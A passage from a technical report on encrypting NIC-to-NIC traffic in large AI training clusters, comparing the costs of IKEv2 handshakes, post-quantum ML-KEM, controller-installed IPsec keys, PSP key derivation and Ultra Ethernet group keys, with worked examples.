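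Timings of the individual cryptographic steps give a more current estimate. Gao and colleagues timed a TLS 1.3 handshake on Intel Xeon Silver 4314 processors. Like an IKEv2 handshake, it consists mainly of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, signatures and certificate checks. With 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, their timings add up to 0.65 milliseconds of processor time for the server and 0.93 for the client. Only the server proved its identity in that breakdown. If the client also signs and the server checks its certificate, as in IKEv2, the totals rise to about 1.33 milliseconds for the server and 1.07 for the client. A NIC that initiates half of its handshakes would therefore average 1.2 milliseconds per handshake, or about 830 handshakes a second per core. A DPU's cores may be slower than a Xeon's, but a DPU has several.

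The number of handshakes depends on the job's collectives, which are operations such as summing gradients across a group of accelerators. In a ring, each accelerator exchanges data with only two neighbours. The table compares a ring, the sparse pattern of 31 partners estimated earlier, mixture-of-experts groups of 128 in which every pair communicates, and a full mesh. It assumes all 65,536 NICs run their handshakes in parallel.

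| Pattern | Peers per NIC | Handshakes in the cluster | Time at 200 a second per NIC | Time at 830 a second per NIC | Memory per NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 65,536 | 0.01 s | 0.002 s | 1.2 kB |
| Sparse training job | 31 | 1,015,808 | 0.16 s | 0.04 s | 19 kB |
| Groups of 128 | 127 | 4,161,536 | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 76 kB |
| Full mesh | 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | 5.5 min | 79 s | 39 MB |

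Even at Dwibedy's rate of 5 or 6 setups a second, the sparse job would be ready in about 6 seconds, while a full mesh would take over three hours. Pairwise keys are therefore practical when NICs set them up only for the pairs that a job uses. A full mesh is wasteful because most of its keys would never encrypt a packet.

These times also assume the work is spread evenly. If every NIC in a full mesh contacted the same NIC first, that NIC would have a queue of 65,535 handshakes. The key manager can avoid this by giving each NIC a different starting point, so NIC 1 begins with NIC 2, NIC 2 with NIC 3, and so on.

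An operator can measure the tunnel setup rate on its own hardware with strongSwan's *load-tester Plugin*, which sets up thousands of tunnels at once. Willi (2012), in *Strongswan IKEv2 Performance (Tunnel Establishment rate per second)*, recommends raising the rate from test to test until the responder drops packets. The plugin belongs only on test machines, because its built-in credentials would let an attacker log in as any user.

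### Post-quantum key exchange

A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman. Someone who taps a cable today could store the handshake and the encrypted traffic, and decrypt both once such a machine exists. Model weights or user data may still be sensitive by then.

*Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Kampanakis, 2026) adds ML-KEM to IKEv2. NIST standardised ML-KEM, and quantum computers are not expected to break it. The initiator sends a temporary public key. The responder uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, then returns the ciphertext, from which only the initiator can recover the secret. In July 2026, a later revision was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication.

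These values are much larger than elliptic-curve ones, which take 32 to 64 bytes:

| Version | Initiator sends | Responder sends |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes |

The two larger versions may not fit in an ordinary 1,500-byte packet alongside the rest of the message, and IKEv2 can split only encrypted messages. The usual solution is a hybrid. The two ends first run ordinary Diffie-Hellman in IKE_SA_INIT, then run ML-KEM in an extra encrypted exchange, IKE_INTERMEDIATE, and mix both secrets into new session keys. An attacker has to break both methods to get those keys. Cisco's *ML-KEM vs Diffie-Hellman* reports that the hybrid adds one round trip and about 2 kilobytes to each handshake.

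A cluster can easily handle the extra data and round trip. With ML-KEM-768, the added data for 31 peers is about 70 kilobytes per NIC. Even a full mesh adds only 149 megabytes, which an 800 Gb/s link carries in about 1.5 milliseconds. Kampanakis also allows any version of ML-KEM in the first exchange if the network guarantees large enough packets, which a cluster using 4,096-byte packets can do. This saves the round trip but gives up Diffie-Hellman as a backup in case ML-KEM proves flawed. Since a round trip inside a building is so short, the hybrid of Diffie-Hellman and ML-KEM is the better choice.

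The extra computation also seems manageable. In *Assessing the Viability of Quantum-Resistant IKEv2 over Constrained and Internet-Scale Networks*, Twardokus, Joslin and colleagues (2025) used strongSwan 6.0.2 to compare 2048-bit Diffie-Hellman with a configuration that combined ML-KEM-768 with post-quantum signatures. They ran 1,000 handshakes with each over each of three long-distance routes, which had round trips of 31 to 259 milliseconds. Set-up times differed by a few dozen milliseconds at most. These tests don't show how many handshakes a DPU could complete per second, which matters more in a cluster.

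Packet loss had a larger effect. At 8% loss, the 95th percentile of data sent per successful set-up rose from 25.6 kilobytes to 1.3 megabytes. Twardokus and colleagues explain that the post-quantum handshake needs at least 40 messages instead of 4, and that losing any one means resending them all. Data-centre cables rarely lose so many packets, but an overloaded responder also drops them. If thousands of NICs start handshakes at once, retries could add to the overload, so the key manager should pace the handshakes.

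An attacker who already has a quantum computer could also try to make two NICs fall back to ordinary Diffie-Hellman. Kampanakis recommends that endpoints refuse any proposal without ML-KEM when they know the other side supports it. An operator who configures both ends can do this easily.

Post-quantum signatures are less urgent, because a forged signature is useful only during a live handshake and cannot expose recorded traffic. *IKEv2 Signature Authentication using ML-DSA* (Steffen, 2025) describes ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method with moderate key and signature sizes. Another standard, *Mixing Preshared Keys in the IKE_INTERMEDIATE and CREATE_CHILD_SA Exchanges* (Smyslov, 2025), lets endpoints mix a pre-shared key into the handshake instead of running ML-KEM. Twardokus and colleagues consider pre-shared keys impractical where endpoints change, but a cluster's key manager could deliver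 one with each job's configuration. The traffic would then be safe from a future quantum computer only if that key stayed secret.

### Fewer or cheaper handshakes

With on-demand handshakes, a NIC contacts a peer only when it has a packet to send there. This avoids unused keys without predicting the job's traffic, but the first packet has to wait. On the timings above, the two processors need a combined 2.4 milliseconds at most, during which an 800 Gb/s NIC could have sent 240 megabytes. In a dense training job, most of these delays would occur in the first step. In a mixture-of-experts job, a pair may first communicate hours later, and an expired certificate would go unnoticed until then. If the key manager knows the job's groups, it should start the handshakes before the job begins.

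Session resumption reduces the work of repeat handshakes. According to Muonics' *Ipsecme Workgroup RFCs*, the responder puts part of the session's state into a ticket, which the other end or a central store keeps. When the two reconnect, the ticket replaces full authentication, avoiding the signatures and certificate checks. This only works for pairs that have connected before, so it helps with restarts more than with new jobs. It also weakens forward secrecy, because IKEv2 resumption derives the new session from the old SK_d without a new Diffie-Hellman exchange. In Gao and colleagues' TLS tests, keeping that exchange during resumption added 338 to 387 microseconds. For 31 peers this is about 12 milliseconds, too little to justify giving up forward secrecy.

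Operators can also speed up the full handshake without weakening it. Gao and colleagues cut the time to check a certificate by about 52% with a short certificate chain, which is practical when one operator issues all the certificates. They also suggest generating temporary key pairs in advance. Together, these steps would reduce the average in the example from 1.2 to about 0.9 milliseconds. The choice of signature method has a larger effect, since signing took 1.34 milliseconds with 2048-bit RSA and 0.14 with the elliptic-curve method.

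A different bottleneck appears after the handshake, because processors that share one security association (SA) must coordinate its packet counter. Most software therefore uses only one processor per SA. *Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2) Support for Per-Resource Child Security* (Antony, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) lets two peers set up several child SAs for the same traffic, each with its own key and counter. In its example, throughput rose from 5 Gb/s with one processor to 40–60 Gb/s with 25 to 30. Each extra child SA needs only a CREATE_CHILD_SA exchange, typically one round trip.

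The same method could suit a NIC with four ports on separate network planes. With one child SA per port, the ports would not need to share a counter, and packets on one plane could not advance the replay window past packets still in transit on another. The NIC would have to store eight associations per peer instead of two, or 248 for 31 peers. Antony and colleagues warn that hundreds or thousands of associations may slow the lookup for each packet, which is another reason to avoid a full mesh.

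### A controller that installs the keys

RFC 9061 describes two ways for a central controller to manage IPsec. In the first, the controller tells the nodes which peers to contact and gives them credentials, and the nodes run IKEv2 themselves. In the second, "IKE-less", the controller generates the traffic keys and writes complete associations into each node. Applied to a cluster, the case for leaving out IKEv2 rests on four premises:

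1. One operator controls every NIC, and the controller authenticates each NIC when it joins. Two NICs therefore don't need to authenticate each other.
2. The controller already decides which NICs may communicate, and it can learn a job's pairs from the job's configuration.
3. Generating a random key and sending it to two NICs takes less computation than a handshake between them.
4. Each NIC can keep one protected channel to the controller, so the cluster needs 65,536 channels however many pairs communicate.

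If these hold, the NICs don't need IKEv2, and a device with little memory or processing power can still use IPsec. Marin-Lopez and colleagues recommend installing policies and keys together in advance, so that traffic doesn't wait for the controller.

The first premise holds in a private cluster, and the second holds for most training jobs. The third and fourth are correct about computation but leave out the work that moves to the controller. Each pair needs two traffic keys, and each key goes to two NICs. The sparse job needs about 4.1 million table entries, or 610 megabytes at 150 bytes each, excluding any larger replay windows. A full mesh needs 8.6 billion entries, or about 1.3 terabytes, so it still requires a lot of memory under central control.

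The controller also takes over jobs that IKEv2 does automatically. It must choose SPIs, replace keys before they expire and make sure that no packet counter restarts under the same key. With IKEv2, a NIC that restarts gets fresh keys through new handshakes, which it can run without the controller if it has kept its configuration. In the IKE-less design, the controller must delete the old associations from all the NIC's peers and install new ones on both sides. Replicated or hierarchical controllers can share the load, but more machines then handle the keys.

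The main objection is that the controller learns every traffic key. Marin-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that IKEv2 is more secure for this reason. An attacker who controls the credentials in an IKEv2 cluster can impersonate a NIC but has to intercept live handshakes to do so, whereas one who copies keys from an IKE-less controller can decrypt traffic recorded elsewhere on the network.

RFC 9061 limits the exposure by requiring the controller to delete keys after delivery and the NICs never to reveal them, even to the controller. The traffic has forward secrecy only if the channels that deliver the keys have it too. These rules protect earlier keys from an attacker who breaks in later, but they don't protect against one who is already inside when the job starts. Installing all of a job's keys in advance would give that attacker all of them at once.

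Controller-IKE, a proposal that Marin-Lopez and colleagues mention, avoids giving the controller traffic keys. Each NIC sends the controller a Diffie-Hellman public key, which the controller passes on to the other NICs. Each NIC can then compute a different secret with each peer without exchanging messages with that peer. Gao and colleagues measured 89 to 265 microseconds for this step, so 31 peers would take 3 to 8 milliseconds. A malicious controller could still substitute its own public keys, unless the NICs sign theirs. Each NIC also uses one private value with all its peers, so forward secrecy depends on how often the NIC replaces that value.

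RFC 9061's first design, in which the controller selects the pairs and the NICs generate the keys, is the better choice for NICs that can run IKEv2. Leaving out the handshakes would save a typical job less than a second, which doesn't justify creating a machine with access to every traffic key. The IKE-less design makes sense mainly for NICs without a suitable processor for IKEv2.

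## Keys the receiving NIC derives: the PSP protocol

In the PSP Security Protocol (PSP), the receiving NIC computes the traffic key from its own secret and a number in the packet. It doesn't have to look up a stored key for every packet, as an IPsec NIC does, and it needs the same few bytes of key storage whether it has ten connections or ten million.

Google designed PSP for its own data centres. Google engineers Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) explain in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that the company's machines run work for many tenants, so every connection needs its own key. The hardware had to support millions of live TCP connections and 100,000 new connections per second at peak. TLS was hard to move into a NIC because the NIC's state has to match the connection's state in the operating system. TLS also does not cover UDP traffic. IPsec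 works with any transport protocol, but existing IPsec hardware was built for a small number of tunnels between sites.

### From device key to traffic key

Each NIC has a device key, a 256-bit random secret that it generates itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* says it must be impossible to read this key out of the hardware. Software can only ask the NIC for traffic keys derived from the device key.

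The NIC replaces its device key periodically, usually once a day, and keeps the previous one so that existing connections continue to work. The top bit of the SPI selects one of these two device keys, and the other 31 bits identify the traffic key.

Suppose NICs A and B want to exchange data:

1. Software on A's side asks NIC A for a receive key. NIC A chooses an unused SPI, derives a key from it and returns both.
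2. Software on B's side does the same with NIC B.
3. The two sides swap their SPIs and keys over a protected channel.
4. NIC A encrypts its packets with the key from B and puts B's SPI in each packet.
5. NIC B reads the SPI, derives the same key again, checks the tag and decrypts the packet.

NIC B does the same in the other direction, using A's key and SPI.

Zahka (2026), in *netdevsim*, a set of patches for a simulated Linux network device, implements the derivation from Google's specification. It uses AES-CMAC, as MKA does:

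Tᵢ = AES-CMAC(device key, i ‖ label ‖ SPI ‖ length)

128-bit traffic key = T₁

256-bit traffic key = T₁ ‖ T₂

Each of the four inputs takes 4 bytes. The label is the text "Pv0" for a 128-bit key or "Pv1" for a 256-bit key, followed by a zero byte. The length is the traffic key's size in bits.

For 256-bit keys, let NIC A choose SPI 00001234 and NIC B choose SPI 80000007, both in hexadecimal. The inputs are then:

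| Computation | Counter i | Label | SPI | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's key, first half | 00 00 00 01 | 50 76 31 00 | 00 00 12 34 | 00 00 01 00 |
| A's key, second half | 00 00 00 02 | 50 76 31 00 | 00 00 12 34 | 00 00 01 00 |
| B's key, first half | 00 00 00 01 | 50 76 31 00 | 80 00 00 07 | 00 00 01 00 |
| B's key, second half | 00 00 00 02 | 50 76 31 00 | 80 00 00 07 | 00 00 01 00 |

A's SPI has a top bit of 0, so NIC A uses its first device key. B's SPI starts with 8, so its top bit is 1 and NIC B uses its second device key. Even if both NICs had chosen the same SPI, their traffic keys would differ because their device keys differ. If an attacker changes the SPI in transit, NIC B derives the wrong key, the tag check fails and NIC B drops the packet.

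The derivation takes little enough computation to repeat for every packet. Each input is exactly one AES block, so each half of a 256-bit key takes one AES operation once the NIC has prepared its device key. The NIC also has to recompute H, GCM's secret authentication value, which takes one more. Encrypting the contents of a 4,096-byte packet takes 256 operations, so these three add little, though they are a larger share of the work for short packets.

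### Why receive storage stays constant

Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh calculate what 10 million connections would need in a conventional table, at 256 bytes per entry:

256 bytes × 2 directions × 10,000,000 ≈ 5 GB

They considered this far more than ordinary NIC hardware could affordably hold. PSP replaces the half used for receiving, about 2.5 GB, with two 32-byte device keys. At 100,000 new connections a second, it also saves the NIC the 100,000 receive-table insertions per second, and the later deletions, that IPsec would require.

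An IPsec entry contains more than a key, and PSP has to do without the rest of it too. The largest item can be the replay window, which PSP lacks. *PSP security protocol* (netdevconf, 2024), a set of slides by Google and Intel engineers from a Linux networking conference, leaves replay protection to the protocol inside the packet. TCP can reject old packets by their sequence numbers and timestamps. Any other transport protocol needs an equivalent check.

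The receiver must also check that each packet's SPI belongs to the connection the packet is addressed to. The NIC accepts any packet that uses a correctly derived key, so without this check a sender with one valid key could address packets to somebody else's connection. Linux stores the expected SPI with each connection and drops packets that carry a different one. The machine's total storage therefore still grows with the number of connections, but the NIC can decrypt a packet without waiting to read any of this stored data.

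The lack of a table makes it harder to withdraw a key. An IPsec NIC can delete one entry, but a PSP NIC will derive the same key again whenever a packet arrives with that key's SPI. Software can reject the decrypted packet, but the only way to make the NIC stop accepting the key is to discard the device key, which also ends every other connection that depends on that device key. For example, according to the Linux documentation, if a host can request the key for any SPI, the driver should replace both device keys when it starts, because a previous operating system may have kept some of the derived keys.

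### Why the sender still needs stored keys

The sending NIC does not have the receiver's device key, so it cannot derive traffic keys and must obtain a separate one for each connection.

Transmission can tolerate a slow key lookup better than reception can, because an outgoing packet can wait in the host's memory until its key arrives. If the NIC needed 1 microsecond to fetch a key from the host for an incoming packet, another 100 kilobytes could arrive on an 800 Gb/s link in the meantime, and the NIC would have to buffer or drop that data.

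To send data, the host gives the NIC a descriptor, a short record of where the data is in memory. PSP lets the host put the key in the descriptor, so the NIC stores no transmit keys. With one descriptor per 4,096-byte packet, 32-byte keys add about 780 megabytes a second of traffic between the host and an 800 Gb/s NIC, which is less than 1% of the link's rate. The overhead is smaller if one descriptor covers several packets.

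Alternatively, the NIC can store transmit keys in a table and let each descriptor refer to an entry. This keeps descriptors short but uses NIC memory again, or requires a cache that sometimes fetches keys from slower memory. Intel's part of the netdevconf slides lists both methods for its driver.

For 10 million connections, 256-bit transmit keys and their SPIs take 360 megabytes, which fits easily in a server's main memory. In the example cluster, a NIC would need 2.4 megabytes in a full mesh, or 1.1 kilobytes with 31 peers.

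A training job gains little from PSP's constant receive storage, because an IPsec NIC with 31 peers needs only about 19 kilobytes, even with large replay windows. This advantage matters more for machines with very many connections, such as storage servers or servers that answer users' requests, and for operators who want a key for each connection instead of each pair of NICs.

### What each packet carries

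A PSP packet begins with the original IP header, followed by a UDP header, a PSP header, the original TCP or UDP packet, and the authentication tag. The Linux kernel source file */linux/include/net/psp/types.h* defines a 16-byte PSP header, which includes the 32-bit SPI and a 64-bit IV. The UDP header takes 8 bytes and the tag takes 16, so PSP adds 40 bytes to each packet, or about 1% of a 4,096-byte packet.

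The netdevconf slides describe filling the IV from a precise clock in the NIC, which also helps measure round-trip times. A clock removes the need for a packet counter per connection, but according to the slides, adjusting it could repeat an IV. The shortest packets occupy an 800 Gb/s link for only about 1.2 nanoseconds, so a clock that ticks once per nanosecond would be barely fast enough to give each packet on a single busy connection a different IV.

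PSP can leave the first part of the inner packet readable while still authenticating it. Google uses this option to keep the port numbers visible, so its network monitoring can attribute traffic to applications. The outer UDP source port can vary between connections, which lets switches spread the traffic over several paths.

### Three ways to deliver the keys

PSP does not specify how the two sides exchange their SPIs and keys. Whatever channel they use must encrypt them, because anyone who reads a key can decrypt the traffic in the direction that key covers. It must also authenticate both sides, or an impostor could request a key and receive one.

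Each PSP key has to come from the receiving NIC, so a central controller cannot generate the keys itself, as it can in the IKE-less version of IPsec. It could only collect keys and forward them, so it might as well leave the exchange to the endpoints.

#### TLS, then PSP on the same connection

Linux developers intended its PSP support mainly for this method. Kicinski (2025), in *add basic PSP encryption for TCP connections*, describes two programs that open a TCP connection, run a TLS handshake over it, and switch to PSP if both ends support it. Linux provides two commands for the switch, and each end runs both:

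1. The program calls rx-assoc. The kernel gets an SPI and key from the NIC and assigns them to the connection, which now accepts packets with or without PSP.
2. The program sends the SPI and key to its peer through the TLS session.
3. When the peer's SPI and key arrive, the program calls tx-assoc to install them. From then on, the connection sends new data with PSP and rejects any incoming data without it.

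The peer may not have reached step 3 yet, so the connection still accepts control packets without PSP, such as acknowledgements. Once the first valid PSP data arrives, the connection rejects those too. If unprotected data is still waiting for the program to read it, tx-assoc fails, and the program has to read that data and try again.

A connection is still vulnerable when it switches to PSP, because nothing authenticates TCP's byte numbers before then. According to the Linux documentation, an attacker on the path could shift these numbers so that the beginning of the protected stream disappears. Programs can detect this by agreeing to begin the protected stream with a "start of PSP" message. If that message does not arrive, the receiver should close the connection.

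Kicinski reports that developers have built the key exchange and the switch to PSP into a version of fbthrift, Meta's library for remote procedure calls (RPCs), requests one program sends to another. They tested it on servers with NVIDIA ConnectX-7 NICs. Applications that use such a library could get PSP without handling keys themselves.

#### An operator's own RPC system

Many operators already have an RPC system in which services authenticate each other and encrypt their messages. Software on one side can request a PSP key through this system and include its own key in the same request. The PSP traffic then runs on a separate connection.

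This suits accelerators better than switching an existing TCP connection. Accelerators usually exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a NIC writes directly into another machine's memory. RDMA programs must already exchange connection details through another channel before they start, so they could add an SPI and a key to those messages.

Each pair needs only one authenticated channel, which can carry keys for any number of connections. Once that channel exists, set-up time depends on how quickly the NICs generate and install keys. According to the netdevconf slides, Google aims for even the slowest of these operations to take about 100 microseconds. A NIC with 31 peers would need 62 operations, one per direction for each peer, which would take about 6 milliseconds if run one after another. A full mesh would take 13 seconds. Intel's engineers asked for commands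 that handle many keys at once, because the kernel interface proposed at the time handled one key per call.

The drawback is that every operator has to design and maintain its own key exchange. Two operators' systems may not work together, and a mistake in authentication could let the wrong machine obtain keys.

#### IKEv2

A cluster that already runs IKEv2 has certificates, policies and software for authenticating NICs, but ordinary IKEv2 cannot set up PSP. A PSP sender has to use the key that the receiving NIC derived, and neither end of an IKEv2 handshake can choose the resulting traffic keys.

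Smyslov (2026), in *Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2) for PSP Key* *Management*, an April 2026 draft, solves this with a mechanism from RFC 9838, the standard for managing group keys with IKEv2. A group's key server has to give every member the same key, so RFC 9838 defines a message field for sending a key that the sender has chosen. The draft uses this field between two peers:

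1. In IKE_SA_INIT, the two ends run Diffie-Hellman as usual and also agree on an algorithm for wrapping keys.
2. In IKE_AUTH, they authenticate each other without creating a PSP association.
3. In a modified CREATE_CHILD_SA exchange, each end sends an SPI and the wrapped key that its own NIC derived. The messages contain no new Diffie-Hellman values or random numbers, because these would have no effect on the key.

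The ends wrap the PSP keys under a key that both compute from the session's root key:

SK_w = prf+(SK_d, "Key Wrap for PSP")

The PSP keys have to wait for the third exchange because the initiator sends the first message in IKE_AUTH. If it included its PSP key there, it would be sending the key to a responder whose identity it had not yet checked. Setup therefore takes six messages instead of four. Inside a building, the extra round trip adds negligible delay, and further PSP keys for the same pair need only the third exchange, without signatures.

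The same IKEv2 session can create both IPsec and PSP associations. An operator could therefore move a cluster to PSP gradually, using PSP only between NICs that support it.

The draft is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. Its security section contains only the words "To be added", and its six-month term ended on 5 October 2026. An operator should not plan a cluster around it yet.

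#### Choosing between them

| Method | What authenticates the ends | Suitable traffic | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS, then PSP | TLS certificates | TCP | Applications or their libraries must manage the switch |
| Operator's RPC system | The operator's existing service identities | Any that the NIC supports | Every operator has to build its own |
| IKEv2 draft | IKEv2 certificates or pre-shared keys | Any that the NIC supports | Unfinished draft |

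For TCP traffic, TLS is the best choice because it is mature and Linux already supports the switch. For RDMA between accelerators, an RPC exchange is the practical option today, and it can run over TLS to avoid inventing new cryptography. The IKEv2 draft would be most useful to operators who already manage IPsec and want one system for both protocols.

None of these methods gives PSP the forward secrecy of ordinary IKEv2. TLS and IKEv2 can protect the delivery of a key with temporary Diffie-Hellman values, but an attacker who extracts a NIC's device key can compute the traffic key from the device key and the SPI, which every recorded packet contains in the clear. Earlier traffic is safe only after the NIC has deleted the device key used to derive its traffic key. This can take up to two days if the NIC replaces its device key daily and keeps the previous one for another day.

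### Support and standards in 2026

Linux has supported PSP since version 6.18, but only for TCP connections, according to the documentation for version 7.1. PSP packets can also carry UDP-based protocols, but RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel's TCP code. An operator who wants PSP for RDMA therefore needs support from the NIC's maker, and should check for it before buying the NIC.

Linux also has no software version of PSP for machines with older NICs. Kicinski argues that nobody would use one in production because software TLS, which encrypts data in larger pieces than single packets, is faster. A Linux program can continue with TLS if its peer lacks PSP. Google wanted PSP on as many connections as possible in a fleet of mixed ages, so it built SoftPSP, a software version that lets machines with PSP NICs communicate with older ones. A new cluster where every NIC supports PSP needs neither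 the TLS fallback nor SoftPSP.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Family psp netlink specification* now includes commands to associate other network devices with a PSP device (dev-assoc) and to remove that association (dev-disassoc). Containers usually have virtual network interfaces without encryption hardware, and the association would let them use the physical NIC's hardware.

*What's next for the PSP Security Protocol* (2026), netdevconf's notice for a July 2026 workshop, lists Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA among the makers of devices with PSP and states that current hardware follows Google's initial specification. The workshop's topics for the next version included confidential computing, which protects a tenant's data from the machine's operator, and NICs that serve several hosts. The Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, released a version 1 PSP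 specification in June 2026. Hardware already in use predates that release, so buyers have reason to ask which specification a NIC implements.

IPsec may also become more like PSP. The netdevconf slides list a proposed new version of Wrapped ESP, which extends IPsec's packet format, as one way to meet PSP's goals within IPsec. It could give operators some of PSP's features without a separate protocol, but receivers would still need derived keys to avoid the table.

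Google has run PSP at scale for longer than anyone else. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh reported in 2022 that Google used it for traffic within and between its data centres, including its cloud customers' traffic, and kept TLS for connections to users and IPsec for links to other companies' equipment. Google has since used PSP in AI fabrics as well. Encrypting in software had taken about 0.7% of Google's total processing power, and PSP saved 0.5%. Combining PSP with a method that avoids copying data in memory tripled throughput for 1-megabyte RPCs. These results are strong evidence that NICs can derive keys at full speed for very large numbers of connections. But Google controls both ends of each connection and has its own system for exchanging keys, which other operators would have to build or adapt.

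## Keys shared by a group of NICs: Ultra Ethernet and cluster-mode PSP

A PSP sender needs a separate key for every connection, because only the receiving NIC has the secret used to derive the key. If all the NICs in a group share the same secret, they can exchange encrypted packets without a handshake, and neither side stores a key for each peer.

The shared secret is a group key, so the operator has to trust every member of the group. Any member can create packets that the others will accept, and can decrypt any packet the group sends, including packets between two other members. To read those packets, a member must first get access to them, for example through a tapped cable or a compromised switch, because the network normally delivers a packet only to its destination.

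### The argument for a group key in training

Ultra Ethernet's transport security sublayer (UET TSS) is built on group keys. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) explains that separate keys for each pair of endpoints need too much storage when a cluster has many endpoints that come and go. Ultra Ethernet connections are also short-lived, which makes a handshake for each one awkward. PSP reduces the storage a receiver needs, and the consortium designed TSS largely to reduce the sender's as well.

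The main argument for a common key in a training job is that the job's ranks (processes that usually each run on one accelerator) already share their data, so the key reveals nothing new to them. The other argument is that setting up a key for every pair takes a lot of resources.

Each rank handles only part of the data, even though the ranks share an owner and a purpose. Large jobs split the weights among accelerators, and most pairs of accelerators in a dense job exchange nothing. An attacker who extracts a group key from one NIC and taps cables elsewhere could collect parts of the model that this NIC never handled. Even ranks that share data shouldn't be able to send gradients in each other's names. If the group includes several customers, those customers don't share data at all.

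Pairwise keys take more time and memory when each NIC communicates with more peers. With 31 peers per NIC, IKEv2 handshakes take too little of either to justify giving up separate keys, but in a full mesh they take a substantial amount of both. A group key therefore helps most where any NIC may need to contact any other at short notice.

All 65,536 NICs in the example cluster need a copy of the group key, and TSS requires the key manager to ensure that every member has the current settings before any of them may send. At an assumed 10,000 deliveries a second, this would take 6.6 seconds, longer than the sparse job's handshakes, which run in parallel. The group key saves time later, because two members that have never communicated can start immediately and a replacement NIC needs one delivery instead of 31 handshakes.

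The argument also depends on NICs hiding the key from the software that uses them, because otherwise a program on any one machine could copy the whole group's key. The consortium requires NICs to store keys and encrypt packets only in a trusted part of the hardware, but it lets vendors decide how to prove that a NIC is genuine. TSS does not protect against an attacker inside that trusted part.

### Secure domains and the SDME

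A secure domain is a set of NICs that share one 256-bit group key, the secure domain key (SDK). Every packet carries a 24-bit secure domain identifier (SDI), which the receiver uses to select the SDK. Each NIC also has an identifier within the domain, either its IP address or a separate 32-bit secure source identifier (SSI).

A NIC's table has room for two SDKs per domain, so an old key and a new one can overlap. The two keys take up 64 bytes, whether the domain has ten members or 65,536. The 24-bit SDI allows about 16.8 million domains, but each NIC supports only as many as its table can hold.

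The secure domain management entity (SDME) is the key manager. It creates domains, issues the SDK and identifiers, and controls which NICs belong to each one. An operator can build it into the software that launches jobs, which already has the list of NICs each job will use.

TSS does not define how the SDME communicates with the NICs, authenticates them or generates keys. NICs from two vendors should be able to exchange encrypted packets once they have the same SDK, but the operator may need different software to install the SDK in each vendor's NICs. This is the largest gap in the design for a cluster with mixed hardware.

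The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists version 1.0.3, released on 16 July 2026, as the current specification. TSS is optional in the specification, so a NIC can support Ultra Ethernet without encryption.

### Three ways to obtain a traffic key

In direct mode, all members encrypt traffic with the SDK itself. Each member includes its own identifier in the nonce so that no two members use the same nonce. The identifier can be an IPv4 address, but a 16-byte IPv6 address does not fit in the 12-byte nonce, so direct mode over IPv6 requires an SSI.

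Cluster mode gives each source its own traffic key, and server mode gives each destination one:

- Cluster mode: traffic key and mask = KDF(SDK, "U1", epoch ‖ Rekey ‖ source)
- Server mode: traffic key and mask = KDF(SDK, "U2", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ destination)

The source and destination are SSIs or IP addresses. The epoch is a 16-bit number that the SDME can raise, for example when a NIC rejoins after losing its packet counter. Rekey is up to 32 bits from the packet counter, so the traffic key changes automatically after a set number of packets. Rekey is always zero in server mode, and also when the operator turns this feature off.

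The KDF runs AES-CMAC three times:

Tᵢ = AES-CMAC(SDK, i ‖ label ‖ 0x00 ‖ context ‖ 352), for i = 1, 2 and 3

The context is everything after the label in the two formulas above. T₁ and T₂ form the 256-bit traffic key, and T₃ supplies a 96-bit mask, for a total of 352 bits. The NIC XORs each nonce with the mask, which hides the value that AES-GCM uses. Different nonces remain different because the same mask applies to every packet under the key.

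Older copies of the specification are unreliable for implementing the KDF. According to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.2 Release Notes* (2026), the pseudocode for assembling the 256-bit key had to be corrected to match the reference implementation. Two NICs that join T₁ and T₂ in different orders cannot decrypt each other's packets.

Direct mode derives nothing, so the NIC has to get its mask another way. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) list only one change to the chapter on TSS, a clarification of how to create the mask.

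Every NIC with TSS must support direct mode. Support for the other two modes is only recommended, so buyers should check which modes a NIC reports.

### One packet from sender to receiver

Suppose that NIC A, at the address 192.168.42.1, sends a packet to NIC B in cluster mode. Both belong to domain 7, and the domain identifies sources by their IPv4 addresses. The specification includes a test example for this derivation with an epoch of 1DC0 and a packet counter of 74E500000023, both in hexadecimal. Rekey is the top 16 bits of the counter, 74E5. The inputs to AES-CMAC are:

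| Input | Value in hexadecimal | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration i | 01, then 02, then 03 | 1 byte |
| Label "U1" | 55 31 | 2 bytes |
| Separator | 00 | 1 byte |
| Epoch | 1D C0 | 2 bytes |
| Rekey | 00 00 74 E5 | 4 bytes |
| A's address | C0 A8 2A 01 | 4 bytes |
| Output length, 352 | 01 60 | 2 bytes |

These add up to 16 bytes, exactly one AES block, so the derivation takes three AES operations. An IPv6 address without an SSI makes each input two blocks long, which doubles the number of operations to six. Even six is few compared with the number needed to encrypt the contents of a 4,096-byte packet.

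The packet then goes through these steps:

1. A looks up domain 7 in its key table and finds the SDK, the mode and the current epoch.
2. A derives its traffic key and mask. It can reuse both for later packets to any destination, until the epoch or Rekey changes.
3. A joins its address, the epoch and the counter to form the nonce C0A82A01 1DC074E5 00000023. The mask in the test example is A7C6992C 26B0BD5D D5C20E0C, so the value that goes into AES-GCM is 676EB32D 3B70C9B8 D5C20E2F.
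4. A adds a security header with the SDI, the epoch, the counter and a one-bit association number (AN), which shows which of the two stored SDKs it used. It encrypts the packet and appends a 16-byte tag.
5. B uses the SDI and AN to find the SDK. It drops the packet if it doesn't belong to domain 7 or has disabled that AN.
6. B takes A's address from the IP header, and the epoch and counter from the security header. It derives the same key and mask, checks the tag, and decrypts the packet if the tag is correct.

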